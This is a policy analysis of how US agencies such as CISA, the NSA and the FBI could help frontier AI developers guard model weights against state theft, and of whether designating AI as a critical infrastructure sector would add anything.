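A developer can at least use tests of a model's abilities to judge how attractive a target it has become. Britain's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 to be the most capable model on individual hacking tasks when OpenAI released it in April 2026, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Foreign intelligence services would want such a model, so OpenAI had a new reason to spend more on guarding it.

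Anthropic also works with the national nuclear laboratories, The Decoder reported in 2025. That August, the company said it had built a classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. The classifier separates dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, and it was right 96% of the time in early tests. The agency could not share weapons secrets, so it supplied a list of warning signs that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see.

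The same method could work against weight theft. The NSA could use its classified knowledge of how foreign hackers break into AI companies to write a list of checks that engineers without clearances could run on their own systems. There is no public sign that it has done so.

### Private talks with the NSA

In August 2026, a top NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency has a key role in the government's new voluntary testing programme, but the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

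Developers could gain a lot from such tests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the best models, or attack them as a real adversary would. In the contacts it describes, though, developers provided more than they received.

Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They thought they could plausibly break it with enough computing power, but had not done so. The administration asked them to pause the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that they did, according to Reuters' sources. Anthropic's work has been on hold since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November.

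Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the research. Helping the companies guard it would be an obvious response. The NSA may have offered such help in secret, but VandeHei describes only the request to stop and points out that the companies still secure and police themselves.

The talks did get the companies a public NSA warning about encryption sooner than they had expected, followed by guidelines. All three welcomed this, but any company can read the guidelines. The NSA has also shown AI companies its proposed rules for code-breaking research, one of which would give the agency the first look at any significant finding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

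VandeHei also reports that the NSA sometimes delays unreleased models, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He likens this to a secret regulatory regime. This is very different from CISA's services, which a company can request or ignore.

Developers also pass on what they learn about attackers. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-backed group had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The company had closed the accounts, notified victims and worked with the authorities. This mainly helped the organisations under attack, but a developer that shares such evidence is well placed to ask what the government knows about the same group's interest in the developer's weights.

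### The White House and CISA

*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures in August 2026. Lawmakers attacked the approach as "ad-hoc", while the companies proposed ideas that would keep them receiving federal contracts. Outsiders cannot tell whether the measures include protection for model weights. The secrecy disadvantages smaller developers, because companies that were not in the talks don't know what to ask for.

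In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which AI developers and essential services would share information about software flaws. Developers have a lot to contribute because their models are good at finding such flaws. They should also benefit, since they run much of the same commercial software as other organizations, and a thief could use a flaw in it to reach their models' weights. How much they benefit will depend on whether software makers fix the flaws before attackers find them, and no results are public yet.

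In October, CISA and the NSA issued guidance on test environments, the closed-off computer systems in which developers try out new models. These systems are mainly meant to keep a model from reaching the outside world, but some of their controls also hinder thieves. For example, blocking outgoing connections from the machines that run a model makes it harder for an intruder to send the weights out. The guidance is free to any developer, but neither agency sends anyone to check whether developers follow it.

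President Trump also has an AI task force, apparently the Super Intelligence Task Force that he chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead. It is unclear how this relates to the Justice Department's task force of the same name. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported in early November that CISA was missing from public discussions of the White House group. Experts told Geller that without CISA the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators on AI security.

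CISA's absence could also matter to developers, because a developer whose main contacts are at the White House or the NSA may never hear about CISA's site visits or penetration tests. Such a developer should approach CISA directly.

### What defence contracts bring

In July 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Defence contracts are not necessarily classified, and there is no public list of which developers have classified ones. But Anthropic said in June 2025 that national security agencies were already using a special version of Claude in classified settings.

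A developer that does classified work can get a facility clearance and personal clearances for some of its engineers, and any Department of War contract makes it eligible for the NSA's free cybersecurity services. None of these entitles the developer to warnings about theft of its commercial models.

A developer can also lose help that depends on a contract if it falls out with the government. In late February 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which effectively blacklisted it. According to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said this was because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to remove safeguards from its model. By June, Fortune (2026) was describing a Commerce Department order as a second blacklisting. The order barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which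 took both offline.

The supply chain dispute also hurt the government, as parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 later in June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). Anthropic was still among the companies that talked to the NSA about encryption in the following months. The two sides evidently kept talking about urgent matters, but a developer's contract benefits may not last through a political dispute.

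### What developers have asked for

Anthropic has made the most specific request. In its March 2025 recommendations for the White House's AI Action Plan, it asked for faster security clearances for people in the industry, and for classified and unclassified channels through which AI developers and intelligence agencies could exchange threat information, much as ISACs do for other industries. The White House adopted part of the idea in its plan for an AI-ISAC.

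In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations signed an open letter about hacking with AI. The letter asked governments to coordinate communication between themselves and industry, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). A letter with so many signatories from technology and finance was bound to be general, but a developer worried about theft needs something more specific, such as a named official who will call when an agency learns that a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal its model weights.

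Developers have also argued that theft of weights is a public danger and not only a commercial loss. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for AI legislation, Anthropic (2026) counts the unauthorised copying of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident". If such theft does endanger the public, the public has an interest both in helping to prevent it and in making developers pay for better protection, though developers are less likely to request the latter.

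### Former spies, advisory councils and staff vetting

Meanwhile, developers are building their own counterintelligence teams. The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired from the CIA. In August 2025, OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Former NSA director Paul Nakasone sits on its board. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the Financial Times report and adds details from Anthropic's securities filing.

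Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its staff. It told the Financial Times that it also vets personnel strictly and controls their access. In its filing, it warns investors that it expects more attempts to get jobs at the company under false identities, and that foreign governments or competitors could put pressure on employees after they join.

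Companies are also changing their buildings. OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to wall off parts of its offices, and keeps private meeting rooms apart from public ones. The Meta unit that builds its most advanced AI has a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Constantin mentions two incidents that support the need for these precautions: a bug in an OpenAI meeting room, and the case of a Russian whom prosecutors charged with stalking employees of the software company Palantir.

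None of this is a government service, even when the person doing it spent a career in government. A former FBI agent has useful knowledge of how foreign intelligence services recruit people, what a suspicious approach looks like and whom to call at the local field office. But the agent no longer sees new intelligence reports as part of the job, and may not use secrets learned at the FBI to help a private employer.

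The company also pays its security staff and sets their priorities. Its security chief can protect the weights but has no power to search a suspect's home or obtain a foreign spy's phone records. A small developer with a strong model may be unable to afford such staff.

Advisory councils are even further from a protective service. In 2025, Anthropic set up a national security council whose members include former senator Roy Blunt, former acting defence secretary Patrick Shanahan and David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA. Such people can explain how Washington works and help the company reach officials, but they don't monitor its systems for intrusions. The Decoder saw the council as formalising Anthropic's growing partnership with the public sector, so its purpose is at least partly to help the company work with and sell to the government.

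### The five RAND security levels

Developers and their critics often measure protection on a scale from RAND, a research institute with long ties to the US military. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines each level by the class of attacker that the developer could probably stop, and illustrates each class with a rough team size, time and budget for a single operation.

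| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers who are not focused on this target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
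| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Moving from level three to level four means defending against a state's team. That team can include people who recruit spies and break into buildings, and it can use powers that criminals lack, such as intercepting phone and internet traffic. A developer therefore can't reach level four just by buying better security software. It also has to consider that a supplier or technician may be working for the attacker, or that a delivery of computer parts may have been tampered with.

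A developer's security level depends on the least protected route to its model weights. RAND's researchers counted 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. A company with excellent encryption could still fall short of level three if one disgruntled engineer could take a copy. The researchers thought no developer could reach level five at the time, and that doing so would probably take years and help from national security agencies.

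The figures predate AI models that can do much of a hacker's work. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). The headline mentions three people, far fewer than the ten in RAND's illustration of level three. The break-in does not prove that the hackers could have reached the weights, but a developer that was safe from ten professionals in 2024 may not be safe from ten who use a frontier model.

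### The reported reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below level three (SL-3), citing two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not verify the report. The fullest retelling is *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

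Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. This is a serious objection, because many of the most important controls can't be seen from outside. An assessor without access can't tell how many employees can open the weight files, or whether an alarm would go off if one of them copied a file. The true security level could be higher or lower than RAND thought.

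Anthropic's risk report, published in August, is better evidence, because the company was about to sell shares to the public and had little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. In the report, Anthropic said its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it had released in 2025, or for stronger ones. It described two threats as "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and state hackers who chain together flaws that nobody else has discovered. It added that no frontier developer met the standard and that it was investing heavily to do so.

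The gap on insiders may help explain a rating just below level three, since RAND's third level includes insider threats. The gap on state hackers would prevent a company from reaching level four, whatever else it did.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered the December account, and neither company immediately responded to Reuters. In November, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it took protecting its technology, data and people seriously "as a matter of national importance". OpenAI gave no details of its defences in that assurance, so outsiders know less about its security than about Anthropic's.

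*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, also puts frontier AI companies at roughly level three. Its agreement with the reviews adds only a little confidence, because outside analysts often rely on the same public statements and few experts. The exact rating is uncertain, but it is fairly clear that neither company can reliably stop a determined operation by a country such as China.

Rosen thinks better protection would require developers to cut their systems off from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could slow the development of new models. Researchers who need permission to open files get less done, and a company that accepts this may fall behind competitors that do not. Anne Neuberger,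 a former deputy national security adviser and NSA official, said that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Rosen also wants the government to give developers classified threat assessments and specialised cybersecurity expertise. Developers can already hire much of this expertise, but it is not publicly known whether any receive such assessments.

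## What would designation add for a frontier AI developer?

Designation would give a frontier AI developer access to almost no services it can't already request. The clearest gain would be a federal agency with a legal duty to provide expertise on AI security. Developers might also get scarce help such as penetration tests sooner, though the law doesn't guarantee this.

Two think tanks argued for designation in the summer of 2026. In June, the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* proposed a new sector for large AI data centres. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* proposed one for the whole AI industry. The ideas that would help a developer most are intelligence reports on threats to AI companies and more money for CISA. The government could provide both without designating AI.

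### The services one by one

In the table, "unknown" means there is no reliable public account of whether frontier developers use the service.

| Service | Open to developers now | Known use by frontier developers | What designation would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site visits by protective security advisors | Yes, if CISA accepts the site as critical infrastructure | Unknown | An easier case for a visit |
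| Cyber Hygiene scans | Yes | Unknown | Nothing |
| CISA penetration tests | Yes, but places are scarce | Unknown | Possibly a shorter wait |
| Continuous monitoring by CISA | Only for certain industrial control systems | Unknown | Little |
| Training and exercises | Yes | Unknown | Possibly exercises written for AI companies |
| Security clearances through DHS | Yes, if a federal official nominates the person | Unknown | An easier case for nomination |
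| FBI briefings and warnings | Yes | Unknown | Nothing |
| NSA cybersecurity services | Only with a Department of War contract or access to its non-public information | Unknown, though several developers are eligible | Nothing |
| ANCHOR-CI councils | Yes, if CISA appoints the company | Unknown | Probably a council for AI |
| Threat exchange through an ISAC | Yes, through the information technology sector's centre | Unknown | Possibly a faster start for the AI-ISAC |
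| Legal protection for shared information | Yes, under the 2002 and 2015 laws | Unknown | A stronger claim under the 2002 law |
| Expertise from a sector risk management agency | Yes, through the information technology sector | Unknown | An agency with a duty to provide AI expertise |
| Asset response by CISA | Yes | None known | Possibly higher priority |
| Threat response by the FBI | Yes | Unclear; Anthropic has worked with unnamed authorities on a hacking case | Nothing |
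| Model testing and talks with the Commerce Department and NSA | Yes, by agreement | Documented or reported for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Nothing |
| Intelligence estimates on risks to AI | No regular service | Unknown | Only if the President also orders them |
| Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation | No | None known | Apparently nothing |

The unknowns make it hard to tell how much help developers lack. Designation would add little if they already use most of these services, and if they have never asked for the services, they could start by requesting them.

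Designation would change the expertise entry most. CISA already leads for information technology, but it has to serve every kind of company in that sector. If AI had its own sector, some agency would have a duty to know about AI in particular. That duty would not create experts, though, and an AI company might still get a generalist. In September, Geller (2026) reported in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* that CISA wanted staff with broad knowledge because its resources were limited. "I need people that can pivot from day to day," said Nick Andersen, the acting director.

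For clearances and site visits, designation would mainly spare an AI company from having to argue that its work counts as infrastructure. It would help in the same way when a developer asks for details about unreleased model weights to be protected under the 2002 law.

Continuous monitoring would change little, because eligibility depends on a site's industrial control systems and not on its sector.

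The AI-ISAC does not depend on designation either, since the White House ordered it without creating an AI sector. Cybersecurity Dive notes that it would be the first such centre for a technology instead of a sector. In February, officials were still working out how to avoid duplicating private groups, according to Nextgov, and creating a new sector would not settle that question.

### The claim about Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation

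CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* reports that designation "unlocks" federal tools, often for free. Its examples are incident response, help keeping operations running, cybersecurity software, real-time threat intelligence and access to Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM). Developers can already request incident response and several kinds of threat information, and the claim about CDM appears to be wrong.

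CISA runs CDM for civilian federal agencies. It helps them install commercial tools that list the devices on their networks, check those devices for flaws and track who has access to what. Each agency sees its results on a dashboard, and CISA sees a summary for the whole government. The program suits CISA's role in federal security because CISA can order a civilian agency to fix a flaw, but it has no general power to order a bank to do so.

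Banks, hospitals and power companies belong to sectors that have been on the list for years, but there is no sign that any of them use CDM. If membership in a sector gave companies access to it, some of them would be using it by now. CyberScoop cites no law or official for its claim, and may have confused CDM with CyberSentry, CISA's monitoring programme for infrastructure companies.

A frontier developer would not miss much. It can buy the same kinds of tools, and it might not want to send CISA a constant feed of information about its internal network.

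### The case for an AI sector

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours more AI regulation, has proposed a critical infrastructure sector that would include model developers, AI data centres, makers of specialised chips and the platforms that deliver models to customers. The group argues that other industries depend on models built by a handful of companies, so one compromised model could cause failures in many places. It also lists the theft of model weights among the threats that set AI apart.

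The group wants the President to designate AI in a national security memorandum and name a lead agency. That agency would work with companies, coordinate the rest of the government and build its own knowledge of AI. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the paper, told CyberScoop that CISA was the best choice because it already manages eight sectors and is used to problems that cross several industries.

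A single contact would be convenient for a developer that now deals separately with the Commerce Department, the NSA, the FBI and the White House. But Geller reported that CISA has been missing from public discussions of the White House AI task force. Naming CISA as lead agency would not necessarily bring it in. At an event covered by CyberScoop, Andersen said that following the lead-agency system strictly mattered less than asking which agency had the best relationship with a company or sector. By that test, many developers would probably keep calling the NSA or the Commerce Department.

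The group would also include AI in the National Risk Management Plan, a report to the President every two years on how the government is reducing risks to infrastructure. Officials writing the AI part might notice gaps, such as that no one is responsible for warning developers about weight theft. However, a plan for AI could end up overdue. NSM-22 also requires a plan for each sector, updated every two years, but the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) pointed out in June that many updates were years late and that some sectors' cybersecurity plans had not changed in over a decade.

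The proposal for intelligence estimates is more promising. An estimate is the intelligence agencies' judgement on a question such as how far China would go to steal a leading model. Under the proposal, the agencies would assess risks to the AI sector and share the results with companies as far as the law allows. Developers can't buy this information, and it could justify expensive precautions, such as moving model weights to machines with no outside connection.

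An estimate describes a general danger, so it can't replace a specific warning. But the President could order the agencies to start work on an estimate immediately, without first creating a sector.

The group's last major benefit for developers is priority. The government would identify the most important AI companies as "systemically important entities" and use that list to decide which to help first.

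### What priority would be worth

Priority matters because CISA can't help everyone. In August, Andersen said the agency was "ruthlessly prioritizing" its work while it tried to restore key services, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The Secretary of Homeland Security told Congress in June that he wanted to hire about 600 people, but CISA did not know when it would reach that number. It hoped the new hires would include regional advisers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Its prospects remain unclear. *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (Geller, 2026) reported that the nominee, Palantir executive Michael LoSapio, avoided those subjects at his November hearing.

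Priority could help frontier developers get penetration tests from CISA. If Congress accepted the proposed cuts, CISA would carry out roughly 160 tests a year, and testing each of ten frontier developers once would use about 6% of them. CISA could manage that, although ten hospitals or water utilities might have to wait.

A new sector is a clumsy way to show CISA's staff whom to help first. The proposed AI sector would contain many companies besides frontier developers, and all of them would have the same status, as would companies in the sixteen other sectors. A list of individual companies would make the priorities much clearer.

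CISA has already drawn up a list of this kind. Starks (2026), in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*, reported in November that the agency had chosen about 100 companies for talks on hardening their systems. A government working group first identified companies whose functions matter most to the economy, public health and safety, national security or defence. CISA then compared these companies with five to six years of intelligence on what foreign hackers seemed to value, including where the hackers had gained a foothold and where their research budgets were going. It gave priority to companies that appeared on both lists.

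The names of the chosen companies are not public, so it is unclear whether a frontier developer is among them. The intelligence test could favour AI companies, since China spends heavily on AI research. The function test is harder to pass, because it favours companies whose services the country needs. CISA also plans to talk to the chosen companies' suppliers, so a developer could be brought in as a supplier to a bank or port that relies on its models.

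The talks include assessments of whether a company could isolate its systems during an attack and then recover. This would help a data centre keep running, but it would help prevent weight theft only if the isolation plan also cut off the machines that hold the weights.

Being on a list does not entitle a company to help. Under Jen Easterly, CISA began identifying the infrastructure whose failure would do the most damage. PubKGroup's *CISA Identifying Critical Infrastructure in Advance of Legislation to Regulate It* pointed out at the time that CISA would need an act of Congress to attach "benefits and burdens" to that list. CISA can still choose to serve listed companies first, as it is doing with the 100.

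### The narrower proposal for data centres

The American Security Project would make AI data centres the 17th critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge. It would limit the sector to the largest sites, those that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work. That threshold comes from Executive Order 14318, a July 2025 order on faster permits.

The think tank worries mainly about outages. Government agencies and infrastructure companies increasingly depend on AI, so a power cut or an attack on a data centre could disrupt them too. The think tank cites the Iranian drone strikes on three Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on March 1, 2026, and attacks with homemade explosives on equipment outside data centres. In a survey it quotes, 61% of data centre professionals named physical security as a leading threat, up from 40% in 2024.

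Protective security advisors are well suited to dealing with some of these dangers. The think tank also wants CISA to bring together the agencies responsible for water, energy, communications and data centres to map how each service depends on the others and run joint exercises. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) gives a good reason for this. Power companies are starting to rely on AI to manage the grid, while AI relies on the grid, so a failure in either could spread to the other.

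The benefits would go first to whoever runs the data centre. A developer that rents space from a cloud company would gain from a better fence and more reliable power there, but its own offices, where someone might recruit an engineer or steal a password, would be no better protected. A small developer whose data centre fell below the threshold would be outside the sector. American designation would not send CISA's advisers to data centres abroad, and the think tank notes that no law defines what the government owes American-linked sites there.

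As well as changing the sector list, the proposal would give CISA more funding and staff, which is its most useful part. Without new staff, a 17th sector would have to share the advisers that the other 16 already use. An extra 20 advisers who understood data centres would help AI companies even if the list stayed the same.

### Hayden and Kolasky

Matt Hayden, a former DHS assistant secretary who oversaw cyber infrastructure risk, discussed the August proposal with CyberScoop. He said that designation marks an industry as part of a function that the population and economy depend on. CyberScoop adds that this status affects how agencies divide their limited resources. Hayden expects the government to cover at least frontier models one day, either in a new sector or in existing ones such as information technology and telecommunications.

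He also expects agencies to fight over which of them would lead. The Commerce and Treasury Departments have played larger roles in AI policy under Trump, and every agency would have to accept the choice. Hayden said the attempt to create a space sector had run into the same problem of "trying to find an owner".

Officials eventually decided against making space its own sector, partly because space systems were already part of so many other sectors, as AI is. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that existing agencies had authority over the main space systems, while nobody has comparable authority over AI. That distinction is fair, but agencies could compete harder to lead an AI sector because none has an established claim. Developers could spend a year or more waiting for a lead agency instead of signing agreements with the agencies they already know.

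Bob Kolasky, who co-wrote *Load-Bearing* and used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, also expects designation eventually, and thinks it will cover companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as well as data centre operators. But he warned against adding an AI sector and telling it to function like the others, because the 16 existing sectors are "all over the place" in how they function. He said it was still an open question whether ANCHOR-CI would improve on the old councils.

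His point matters for predicting the benefits of designation. AI might get a council that rarely meets and an agency with two people who know the subject, while supporters tend to imagine the kind of attention that the best-organised sectors receive. Designation also doesn't guarantee lasting support. DHS made election systems a subsector of government facilities in January 2017, and they later got their own information-sharing centre, but CISA stopped funding it in 2025.

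### Objections to designation

Most of the services need no designation, but CISA may refuse any request, so eligibility does not guarantee help. Designation might still help, because staff who regard AI companies as part of their job will probably respond faster and may offer assistance before a company asks. But CISA's director could get much of the same effect by instructing staff to treat frontier developers as infrastructure companies.

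Large developers may also have stronger security teams than CISA can send. The American Prospect describes an Anthropic job that pays $180,000 to $230,000 to investigate threats, including foreign states targeting the AI industry. A CISA adviser who visits for two days is unlikely to find much that such a team has missed.

Maksimov answers, in a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, that companies alone can't protect AI systems from attacks on the whole sector. She is right that no company can provide some defences itself. OpenAI, for example, can't intercept a foreign intelligence service's messages or arrest its agents. But the NSA and FBI do that work, and designation would not expand what either may do for a developer.

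Smaller developers have a better case for designation. Imagine a start-up with 40 employees whose new model is nearly as good as the market leaders'. It can't afford a team of former intelligence officers, and it is too small to join the FBI's council for large companies. A free penetration test could be the first serious test of its network security. The company can already request one, but it may not know that, and CISA may never have heard of the company. An agency responsible for AI would have reason to look for such companies.

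Suppliers could benefit in the same way. The American Security Project points out that data centres buy power equipment and cooling controllers from a small group of vendors with opaque supply chains. One of these vendors might have remote access to several AI sites and only one person responsible for security. Helping it would also protect the large developers that use those sites. However, a firm that sells the same cooling controls to hospitals and AI companies might not count as part of the AI industry, depending on how the sector is defined.

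The hardest objection to answer is that CISA's services mostly find common weaknesses and were not built to stop a foreign state from stealing model weights. A developer at RAND's fourth level must withstand skilled state teams that can also recruit its staff. Supporters respond that designation would lead to better services. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests a CISA task force to audit the physical, cyber and personnel security of AI data centres. It also wants the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, to pay for new security technology, which could include hardware that does not reveal secrets through its sounds or changes in its power use.

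Both ideas address theft by states more directly than CISA's current services. Auditors with real access could also replace some of the guesswork about how secure OpenAI and Anthropic are. Congress would have to pay for the work, but it could do so without waiting for the President to designate AI.

Sources told Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, that designation would serve largely to increase surveillance of people who criticise AI. Companies can already report people to the FBI, so designation would add little legal power, but a dedicated AI council could make sharing such information routine. The attacks on data centres are a reason to share information about violence, but an AI council should limit its exchanges to threats such as theft and sabotage, and exclude lawful protest.

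### Three other ways to get the same help

A frontier developer can present itself as part of an existing sector, information technology. This requires no presidential decision and avoids most of the dispute over which agency would be in charge, because CISA already leads that sector. CyberScoop reports that ANCHOR-CI also lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors, which probably refers to seats on their councils. Either route would give the developer a recognised place in the system within weeks or months.

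The drawback is that AI would be one subject among many. Most information technology companies don't have one set of files that a foreign government would spend millions to steal. CISA could reduce this problem by creating an ANCHOR-CI industry council for AI developers and cloud companies. The council would give them most of the coordination they could expect from a new sector, including a private place to discuss model weight theft.

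The government already works with frontier AI developers through arrangements that did not require a new critical infrastructure sector. OpenAI and Anthropic have direct agreements with the Commerce Department on model testing. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) describes the wider voluntary system that Trump ordered in June. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, uses frontier models such as Anthropic's Mythos to send warnings and fixes to government and private defenders, according to S&P Global (2026).

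An agreement about weight theft could be much more specific than designation. The NSA or FBI could name an official to call the developer, promise to seek an unclassified extract of each warning, and help a few engineers get security clearances. The NSA could also test the commercial systems that hold the weights. NSPM-11 already directs agencies to partner with willing companies, which gives the agencies a reason to negotiate.

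These agreements favour companies that officials already know. The NSA has little reason to negotiate with a 40-person start-up it does not know. The government may also want something in return, such as early access to models or influence over their release. A standard agreement, published with only the sensitive parts removed, would make this route fairer.

A classified defence contract can bring clearances and NSA services, which are more practical help than designation would guarantee. But this help may not extend to the commercial network that holds the weights.

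The government can also end its relationship with a developer. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, according to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026).

Designation has an advantage here because an agency's duty to a whole sector would not depend on one company's contract. CISA could still turn that company away, but the company could cite the duty when arguing for help. Even so, a direct agreement is the best option for a large developer because it can cover the commercial weights and be in place sooner. A small developer should start with the existing information technology sector and ask CISA for a penetration test, because an agreement or a new sector may take a long time.
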